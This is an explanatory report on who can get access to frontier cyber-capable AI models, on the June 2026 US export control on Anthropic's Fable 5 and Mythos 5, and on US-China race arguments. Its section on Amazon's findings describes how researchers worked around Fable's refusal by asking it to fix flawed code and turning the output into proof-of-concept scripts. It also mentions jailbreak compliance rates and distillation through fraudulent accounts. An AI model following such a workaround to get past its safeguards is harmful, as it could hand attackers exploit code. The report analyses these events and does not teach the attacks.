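Anthropic also continues to look for misuse after it grants access, and it requires most members to let it retain their data for this purpose. It plans to let eligible customers store the data in cloud systems they control. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

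Approval does not necessarily give defenders fuller access to the best model. An incident responder with Daybreak Blue can use GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its ordinary safeguards unless the responder's organisation has Daybreak Red. Anthropic is more generous, since even Defense Access includes its Mythos models.

### Whom the companies exclude

Anthropic does not allow customers in China and certain other places to use its models. Some Chinese companies got around this through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) extended the ban to any organisation that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in an unsupported region. A Singapore firm that is 60% owned by a company with headquarters in China therefore cannot become a customer, even if all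 its staff and computers are in Singapore.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for blocking sales to Chinese firms. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and subsidiaries may find it hard to resist that pressure. Chinese companies could also use Anthropic's models for distillation, which means training another model on their outputs to copy their abilities. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that no American AI company had restricted sales in this way before, and that Anthropic expected to lose revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

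The rule is easy to apply, but it does not depend on who would suffer from an attack. If a Chinese company owned most of a European port operator, Anthropic could not help the operator investigate an intrusion, even though European businesses would bear much of the damage. Anthropic could reply that it cannot tell which subsidiaries would pass on what they learned. That concern is reasonable for a model that writes exploits, but less persuasive for a service that returns only a patch.

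The ownership rule does not exclude Chinese citizens who work for, say, a French bank. In June 2026, however, the US government told Anthropic to keep two models from foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

When deciding who gets verified access, Anthropic also considers the laws where an organisation operates, the risk that someone could divert the model's capabilities, and the risk that a government could force the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These criteria could rule out an applicant in a country where anyone can buy an ordinary Claude subscription. OpenAI likewise excludes some regions from Daybreak, though people there can still use ChatGPT.

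An organisation that wants to use the least restricted version of Claude, such as a European power company testing its grid, has to pass a review in which the US government takes part. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

### What countries without a frontier model can do

Nearly every country has to get its frontier models from abroad. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), a commentary from the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, describes two strategies for "middle powers". One is alignment, in which a country offers an American or Chinese company benefits such as public data, energy or preferential treatment, and hopes for access in return. According to the commentary, alignment has merit because the next big advance in cyber capability will probably come from the US or China. But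 it argues that alignment does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis, and that hosting a company's data centres does little for cyber defence. It recommends coordination instead, in which middle powers share information about threats, help each other respond to attacks and negotiate as a group.

The commentary, published on 3 June, described the rest of the world as excluded from these capabilities, but Anthropic had extended Glasswing to more than 15 countries the day before. Its argument about alignment still holds, because an organisation that has access can lose it. Later that month, after Anthropic had suspended Mythos 5, the US government let it restore the model to a set of American organisations first. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its international partners and the remaining American ones. The countries on the Financial Times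 list are all friendly to the United States, but that did not give them priority.

Negotiation has nevertheless led to some offers of access. According to Chatham House, OpenAI decided to give the European Commission access to its cyber model, and Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after talks. Reports differ on whether the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, has received access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that ENISA and NATO had received it, while The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* describes ENISA's terms as apparently still under negotiation.

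Britain, which had expertise to offer, received Mythos Preview through its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute published an evaluation in April, and the model was the first to complete both of the institute's simulations of multi-step attacks. Some others got information but not necessarily a model. OpenAI briefed members of the Five Eyes alliance on its new cyber product in April, as Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports. In May, Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. A briefing may help a regulator warn banks, but it doesn't let either of them search their own software for vulnerabilities.

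A small country with neither a large market nor a specialist institute has less to bargain with. Chatham House suggests that countries negotiating as a bloc could appeal to AI companies' interest in keeping governments' trust and avoiding widespread disruption. A bloc could also buy access jointly and run a shared team to scan its members' public systems. A company would lose more by refusing a bloc than by refusing one small country. But if the model were American, the bloc would still depend on the US government, because export controls would apply even if the bloc had a purchase contract.

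The same countries could spend the money on hardware for an open-weight model, which no foreign government could switch off. The best open-weight model is not far behind the leading hosted models, but it is Chinese, which would rule it out for some governments.

Much of the most useful defensive work doesn't need a frontier model. In its 22 May update on Glasswing, Anthropic advised organisations to install patches faster, require multi-factor authentication, tighten their default network settings and keep thorough logs. It noted that many publicly available models can already find large numbers of flaws, even if they miss the most sophisticated ones. Customers had used one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. A country with unpatched machines in its hospitals would probably gain more from fixing those than from joining Glasswing.

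The lack of a frontier model matters more for software that only one country uses. Microsoft will search for flaws in Windows for all its customers, but no foreign company is likely to search a small country's tax or land registry system. If an attacker gets a Mythos-class model first, they could find flaws in those systems that the defenders had no means to find.

### Patches for people who never use the model

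The developers respond to the charge of unfairness by arguing that most people can benefit from a model without having access to it. A few organisations maintain the operating systems, browsers and code libraries that nearly everyone uses, so if they find and fix flaws early, everyone who installs the updates is safer. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the purpose of Glasswing as giving defenders time to fix flaws before similar models become widely available or reach criminals.

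Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. The maintainers have patched the flaw. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Firefox users in Nairobi or Beijing get those fixes as easily as users in Chicago. By 22 May the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as high or critical severity.

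However, finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 90.6% were real, though 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. The Cloud Security Alliance used a broader count of 1,596 reported flaws, of which maintainers had patched 97, or about 6%.

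In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) found the low number of patches strange and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details that would let others check its results. Anthropic says that the usual 90-day period for repairs had barely begun, that some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and that volunteer maintainers were overloaded, with some asking it to report flaws more slowly. This is plausible, and the figures cover open-source projects rather than the commercial partners, who can assign paid staff to fix their own code. But if maintainers are overloaded, giving the model to more people who search for flaws would not help much unless more people were available to repair them. In August Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software, including by automating some of the patching.

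Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right, the excluded countries are missing less than they fear. Mozilla's results suggest he is wrong. It found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had with Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier, though some of the difference could come from changes in the browser or in how hard Mozilla looked.

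### A small firm with an intruder on its network

Early access for software makers does little for a company that is already under attack. A patch may close the hole the intruder used, but it won't show which files they copied or whether they left another way in. A patch also doesn't help if the intruder logged in with a stolen password.

Suppose a firm of 30 people finds an intruder and the ordinary models refuse to examine the malicious code. The firm can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days, down from a target of seven business days in October. But if the firm uses Claude through one of the large cloud companies, it gets Mythos about five business days after approval. The intrusion at Hugging Face was over within five days, so an intruder could finish before the firm has the model.

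Few firms of this size have their own investigators, so they are more likely to hire a security company. That company can use the stronger models for its clients if it has arranged this in advance. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service, and the client receives only the finished work. OpenAI has a partner programme that lets security vendors use its models in the products and services they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Approved vendors are probably the best way for small firms to benefit, because each vendor can serve many of them.

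The developers have also offered subsidies to defenders with small budgets, mostly in the United States. In September OpenAI announced $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over six months for water utilities, community banks, local governments and others. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reports that the programme will begin in the United States and reach partner countries later. OpenAI also promised to approve every verified American government body for Daybreak Blue, at half price. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that Anthropic offered $15 million in credits to state, local, tribal and territorial governments.

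In June, when it had about 200 partners, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The new application process could close much of that gap for firms in countries where Anthropic and OpenAI do business. During an intrusion, a small firm that is in an excluded region or has a majority Chinese owner may have to either use an open-weight model or do the work by hand.

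## What happened when the United States put two AI models under export control?

A defender approved by an AI company can still lose access to a model if a government intervenes. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The government used an export control, which legally requires a licence to send an item abroad or release it to a foreign person. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of the export laws because it restricted the mere use of a model. The order lasted 18 days and cut off American defenders too.

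### From release to shutdown

On 2 June, President Trump issued an executive order on AI security. It told federal agencies to set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before release (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic had already let American and British government testers examine Fable 5's safeguards. A person close to the company said the US government had approved the launch, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

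On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a few partners in Project Glasswing. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud business, had found a way around one of Fable's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

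At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

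The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. If it had checked passports at sign-up, it might have been able to keep serving individual Americans, but every business customer would still have had to sort its staff by nationality. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the Glasswing partners should still have had the earlier Mythos Preview, a strong cyber model, and lost only the improvements over it.

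On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number of partners at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The model with fewer safeguards came back first. This order makes some sense because Anthropic knew who was using Mythos 5 but could not know who all the public users of Fable 5 were.

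Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that he based the decision on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, with staff and computing power to help them.

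These conditions bound only Anthropic, but on the day of the partial exemption, another AI company announced that it would release its newest models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the company did so at the government's request.

### What Amazon's researchers found

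Most of what the public knows about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, a specialist in how companies handle reports of software flaws. Anthropic showed her the report privately and asked for her opinion.

According to her account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and another Anthropic model, Opus, to review the code for security issues, and Fable refused. They then asked the models to fix the code. Through several manual steps, they turned the output into scripts that test whether a patch works.

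Such a script has to attempt what the patch is meant to prevent. If the patch adds a missing length check, for example, the script sends an oversized name. Security researchers call this a proof of concept. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* that a proof of concept can give an attacker a blueprint, but that security teams also use it to understand how to protect a system.

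Moussouris denies that the researchers bypassed anything. In her view, they made an ordinary defensive request and the model did what a defender would want. But Anthropic calls the technique a minor bypass that reached a task its safeguards block only out of caution. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5.

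Anthropic wanted its products back on sale and chose Moussouris as its reviewer, but she has relevant experience and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic also named the models it tested, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that the administration responded by calling Moussouris a "radical Democrat", but her politics have no bearing on whether a weaker model can find the same flaws.

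The comparison leaves a gap because Amazon's researchers used flaws that people already knew about or had planted. Weaker models could find those, but someone who used the same wording on an important program might have obtained flaws that only Fable could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Stamos agreed that the technique was limited. He told Axios that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs. He added that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack. If he is right, Amazon found a real inconsistency in Fable's safeguards but not a way to use Fable as a weapon.

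Moussouris also predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence. She was half right, because the wider classifier Anthropic then trained blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms.

### The risk from foreign military intelligence

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. This was a serious worry, and much of the support for it comes from Anthropic, which describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had those abilities too, and only its safeguards kept the public from using them. A foreign service that bypassed the safeguards would have gained much of the benefit of stealing the model.

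Anthropic had also acknowledged that its safeguards were imperfect. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. An intelligence service has the resources to keep looking for one, and can open accounts through front companies in friendly countries. According to Baran, reviewers at the National Security Agency, like Amazon's executives, had raised concerns about jailbreaks. Mayer Brown doubts the order's legal basis but accepts that the public record gives some factual support to the fear that foreign intelligence services would use the models.

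There is a reasonable argument for acting before all the facts are known. If officials shut down a safe model for two weeks, they can turn it back on and most users will recover, but if they wait two weeks and the model turns out to be unsafe, a foreign service may have collected exploits that nobody can take back. On 12 June the models had been out for only three days, so a pause would disrupt users about as little as it ever would.

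This argument supports a pause better than it supports the order Lutnick issued. Anthropic already refused customers in China, so an order covering only users there would have added little, and it made sense to look beyond China. But a spy who can pose as a French programmer can also pose as an American one. A ban on foreign nationals would have excluded millions of harmless people without reliably stopping an intelligence service. Anthropic's complete shutdown did stop everyone, but the company cut off all users only because it could not carry out the order as written.

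The government also gave little evidence that the risk had become urgent. According to Anthropic, the letter included no details of the security concern, and officials had described only one narrow jailbreak, and only verbally. A commentary from CEPA, a Washington think tank, objected that the government had disabled a model it had reviewed and cleared before launch. In July a member of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), about a press report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler replied, according to S&P Global. He said BIS had evaluated the risks of spreading the model and, when pressed about the analysis, pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

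Anthropic reports that researchers from that centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts may both be true, because strong safeguards can still leave a risk that a government is unwilling to accept. But if the old safeguards were already so strong, it is hard to say why the models were too dangerous on 12 June and acceptable on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) also found it unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

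Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it as a "supply-chain risk". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that a federal judge struck down the blacklisting in August. This history makes the suspicion understandable, but the ruling concerned a different action by a different department, so it is not evidence that Commerce was retaliating too.

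Europeans suspected that Washington was showing it could switch off their technology. Christakis (2026) rejects this in *The Anthropic episode*. He thinks the order, whether a legitimate or a disproportionate response to a security problem, was not aimed at Europe or any other ally. This seems right, since American customers lost the models at the same time. It is limited comfort to a European bank, which also lost access and had no say in the negotiations to restore it.

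### The open letter from security professionals

On Sunday 14 June, Stamos and other security professionals published an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", asking Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to lift the order. More than 40 people had signed by that evening, including executives and researchers from Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Nvidia. Axios's last reported count, on 16 June, was nearly 150.

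The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. They said the jailbreak allowed only secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive capability. According to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, they described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They pointed to other American models and Kimi as alternatives.

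These arguments conflict. If other models are nearly as good, defenders could have used those for 18 days and lost little. If Fable and Mythos are much better, losing them hurt defenders, but a foreign intelligence service would also have had more to gain from them. The signatories can partly resolve this conflict by distinguishing between tasks. For the code review in Amazon's report, the alternatives were good enough that the order denied attackers nothing. For the harder work that Glasswing partners did with Mythos 5, the alternatives were worse, but those partners were vetted and had nothing to do with the jailbreak of Fable. On this view, the government was wrong to restrict both models because of a problem with the safeguards on one.

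Stamos also worried about what would happen next, telling Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". That overstates it, because the order covered two models and the government withdrew it. But after what happened in June, a company might make its next model refuse more security work than necessary, and few outsiders would be able to tell why. This would leave American defenders short of tools that American companies could supply. They would then need foreign models because of decisions in Washington, which a later administration could reverse.

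### The legal basis for the order

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president power to control exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS exercises most of that power through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually publishes a rule that names an item and the destinations for which it needs a licence, so every exporter can read the rule.

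BIS instead uses an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for something. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. A letter takes effect quickly, and the foreign buyer gets no warning. Kessler told Congress that letters also do not necessarily get the review by other departments that licence applications get, and that there was no such review in June.

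One of the two provisions Lutnick cited is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether he had followed the consultation and public notice process that the act requires for such controls, and whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

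The other provision, section 744.22 of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used it to restrict every foreign person in the world, so Anthropic needed a licence to let even civilians in countries such as Belgium use Fable. Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying these grounds so broadly.

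### Is answering a prompt an export?

The government can use either provision only if there is an export. Lutnick's letter covered both sending the models out of the United States and "deemed exports". The deemed export rule applies to a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. For example, if an engineer in California gives controlled technology to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to China.

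A lawyer in Toronto who types a question to Fable 5 gets an answer but never receives the weights. BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if they do not receive the code or any controlled technology. Companies have relied on these opinions ever since.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar point about deemed exports. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology does not count as a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A person who chats with Fable learns nothing about its weights or design. Giving the weights to one of Anthropic's foreign engineers, however, probably is a release. The order's legal basis was therefore much stronger for a few of Anthropic's own employees than for the public.

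The government could reply that a user can extract the technology through distillation, which means training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. In response, the Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. A skilled person can sometimes recover a program's source code, which a programmer wrote, from its object code, which a computer runs. The deemed-export rule still exempts object code, so the possibility of laborious extraction does not seem to be enough for the rule to apply. The comparison is good, but a court might decide that distillation is easier or more damaging and treat it differently.

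Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, is more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he calls its legal authority plausible but the facts murky. He has suggested that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop a controlled item. This reading avoids the argument about access, because the user plainly receives the answer. But the government would have to specify which answers and items it meant, whereas Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole.

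Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that BIS does not have the power yet. The bill is some evidence of that, though legislators also write bills to clarify powers an agency may already have. Overall, the case that BIS lacks the power is stronger, mainly because BIS had told companies for more than a decade that its controls did not cover remote access.

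### A lawsuit without a ruling

A court nearly had to decide whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The Next Web (2026) adds that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement. Legion mainly argued that Commerce had exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

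The government withdrew the controls a week later, and Legion then dropped the suit. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports a warning from Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, that every company building on American AI still faced the threat of arbitrary disruption. She was speaking for her client, but the legal position is much as she describes it, because no judge has ruled on whether Commerce may restrict access to a hosted model.

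The uncertainty helps the government. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they ignore the process in Trump's executive order. That process is voluntary, but a company that has watched a competitor lose its best products overnight has a strong reason to take part, even if it thinks it would eventually win in court.

### The rule on model weights

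The United States had a published export control on some AI models in June, but the government was not enforcing it. The Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, which required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

Some accounts, including the Harvard essay, treat the rule as having ended that day. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, noted in its 12 May decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained legally in effect until Commerce finished the formal steps to remove it. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, since the government has five years to bring a case.

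Commerce took those steps in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule removed the control on model weights along with most of the Diffusion Rule. The rule's provisions on remote access concern chips. They require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, concludes that this narrows the old position on remote access without entirely overturning it.

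As of December 2026, no published rule specifically requires a licence for model weights, yet the government's only attempt to control a frontier model was against a company that had not released its weights. This is odd, because a developer can cut off hosted access but cannot recall released weights.

### The Wassenaar precedent

Export controls had affected cyber defenders before. Several dozen countries coordinate their controls on weapons and dual-use technology under the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 2013 they added "intrusion software" to the controlled items to restrict the trade in tools for breaking into computers. Moussouris, who later served on the American expert group that renegotiated the text, says the wording was so broad that it also covered defensive work.

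Defenders often have to send dangerous material across borders. A researcher in one country who finds a flaw in a program made in another may need to send the maker a working exploit to prove that the flaw is real. An incident responder may need to share an attacker's code with a foreign colleague while the attack is still going on. If each of them needs a licence first, the attacker can finish before the licence is granted. Moussouris and the other negotiators won exemptions for defensive activity, but it took them years.

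She sees the June order as the same mistake. Both cases do have the same cause, which is that a rule about attack methods also restricts the defenders who need them. But her claim that restricting the models does nothing to impede attackers goes too far. An attacker who wanted Fable had to use something else for 18 days, which was somewhat of an impediment if the alternatives were worse.

The June order was also narrower in one respect than the Wassenaar wording, which controlled defenders' own work whichever tools they used. Under the June order, a German researcher could still send an exploit to an American company and use any other model to write it. But the Wassenaar text was public, so experts could object to particular words and propose better ones. Nobody outside the government could do that with the June order before it took effect, because it was a private letter. The government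 corrected the June order far more quickly, but by negotiating with a single company.

The two controls differ most in their exemptions. The Wassenaar negotiators exempted kinds of work, so any defender doing that work qualifies, even one unknown to the government. In June the government instead exempted organisations it had approved. This was easier for a hosted model, because a provider can check a customer's name against a list, but small security firms and all defenders abroad had to wait until the government lifted the order for everyone.

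## What is the case for seeing AI as a US-China race, and what is the case against?

Lutnick said he restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to keep them from the military intelligence services of China, Russia and other countries. Many people in Washington believe more broadly that the United States and China are racing to build the most capable AI, and that the winner will gain lasting power over the loser. If they are right, a government has a reason to keep its best models from its rival even when some defenders also lose access. Otherwise, those defenders may be losing useful tools for little benefit.

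### Anthropic's argument for a lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May, makes one of the most detailed arguments for staying ahead. It starts with computing power. Developers need huge numbers of advanced chips to train a frontier model, serve customers, and run the experiments that lead to better training methods. American and allied companies make the best chips, and US export controls limit how many China can buy. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

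In May Anthropic put the American lead at only "at least several months", even though Chinese companies have so few chips. It attributes the small gap to the talent of Chinese researchers and to two loopholes. Chinese companies smuggle American chips or rent them in data centres abroad, and they copy American models through distillation. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that Anthropic had earlier accused three companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington closed both loopholes.

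Anthropic wants this lead because of what the Chinese Communist Party could do with the best models. Repressive governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and AI could do much of that work. In Xinjiang, state security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data on a large scale. Anthropic also argues that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the party would have had first use of it and could have hacked further into critical American infrastructure.

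The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has a long lead in AI, and defenders in democracies use the better models to fix vulnerabilities before Chinese hackers can exploit them. In the other, Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, and the Chinese military has gained access to more infrastructure in most countries.

Anthropic also claims that a lead would make it easier to cooperate with China on safety. When companies are level, each feels pressure to release a model before testing it properly, and governments avoid new rules for fear of falling behind. A country that is well ahead has time to be careful and something to offer Beijing in a negotiation. Anthropic doubts that Chinese companies would be careful otherwise. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. In US government tests, a DeepSeek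 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

Anthropic stands to gain from the policies it recommends, since they would hold back its cheaper Chinese competitors. It published the paper during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls. But unlike many advocates of racing, Anthropic concedes that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. It expects the contest to continue indefinitely, so a lead would bring benefits only while it lasted.

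### What Washington means by winning

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 with "Winning the Race" in the title. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which opposes racing, quotes the plan's statement that it is "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches capable people at most mental tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump himself as declaring, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

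The administration and Anthropic agree that America should win but disagree about what winning means. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said victory meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. On this view, the United States wins by selling as much of its technology as it can. Sacks has argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips, because otherwise China will have more reason to make its own. The administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, with conditions. Anthropic also wants to sell American AI abroad, but it would deny China the chips.

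So two people can both see AI as a US-China race and still disagree about whether to sell China the most important input. That view gives them a reason to seek an advantage, but whether they should sell also depends on what the advantage consists of and how long it would last.

### Ding's objections

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions seven of Anthropic's assumptions. He starts with its forecast of when AI will be smarter than almost all humans. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected this by 2026 or 2027, and in its paper the company now expects it by 2028. Ding says he has heard since 2017 that it is two years away.

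Ding's more important objection concerns how quickly new technology changes a country's power. Anthropic says a government could put a new military capability into use within weeks. Ding has studied more than ten technologies with many uses, such as electricity, and found that countries took decades to absorb them. Electricity changed armed forces gradually, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He accepts that AI might spread faster if it speeds up its own development. But he notes that when OpenAI had a small team build a product using only AI-written code, the engineers for a while spent every Friday cleaning up bad output.

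If AI takes ten years to change the balance of power, chip controls look worse, because China would have time to build its own chip industry. This argument is good for armies and economies but much weaker for cyber attacks. An attacker with a model that writes exploits needs no new factories or military doctrine, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. Defenders do have to wait for changes to spread, since each organisation must install each patch. Slow adoption could therefore make a rival's new hacking model more dangerous.

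Ding also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States if their models were equally good. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate, even though China has large cloud companies. He rejects the choice Anthropic presents between an American future and an authoritarian one, partly because the two countries' industries are so entangled. For example, the American search company Perplexity lets its subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 two months later was another example.

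He leaves three of the seven assumptions to footnotes, and two of those matter a great deal for security. On the claim that the party would get first use of a Chinese Mythos, he concedes "some validity", because China's rules on reporting software vulnerabilities might oblige a company to tell the government first. The rules do not make clear whom they cover. On distillation, he argues that Anthropic is a poor champion of intellectual property because it paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated books. Even if he is right, that is not evidence of how much Chinese companies depend on copying. If they depend on it heavily, blocking it would lengthen the American lead.

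The other footnote casts doubt on whether a large American lead would make AI safer. Ding warns that tighter chip controls would damage cooperation with China. Anthropic supports both the controls and cooperation, but says little about how one might harm the other.

### Who tells the race story

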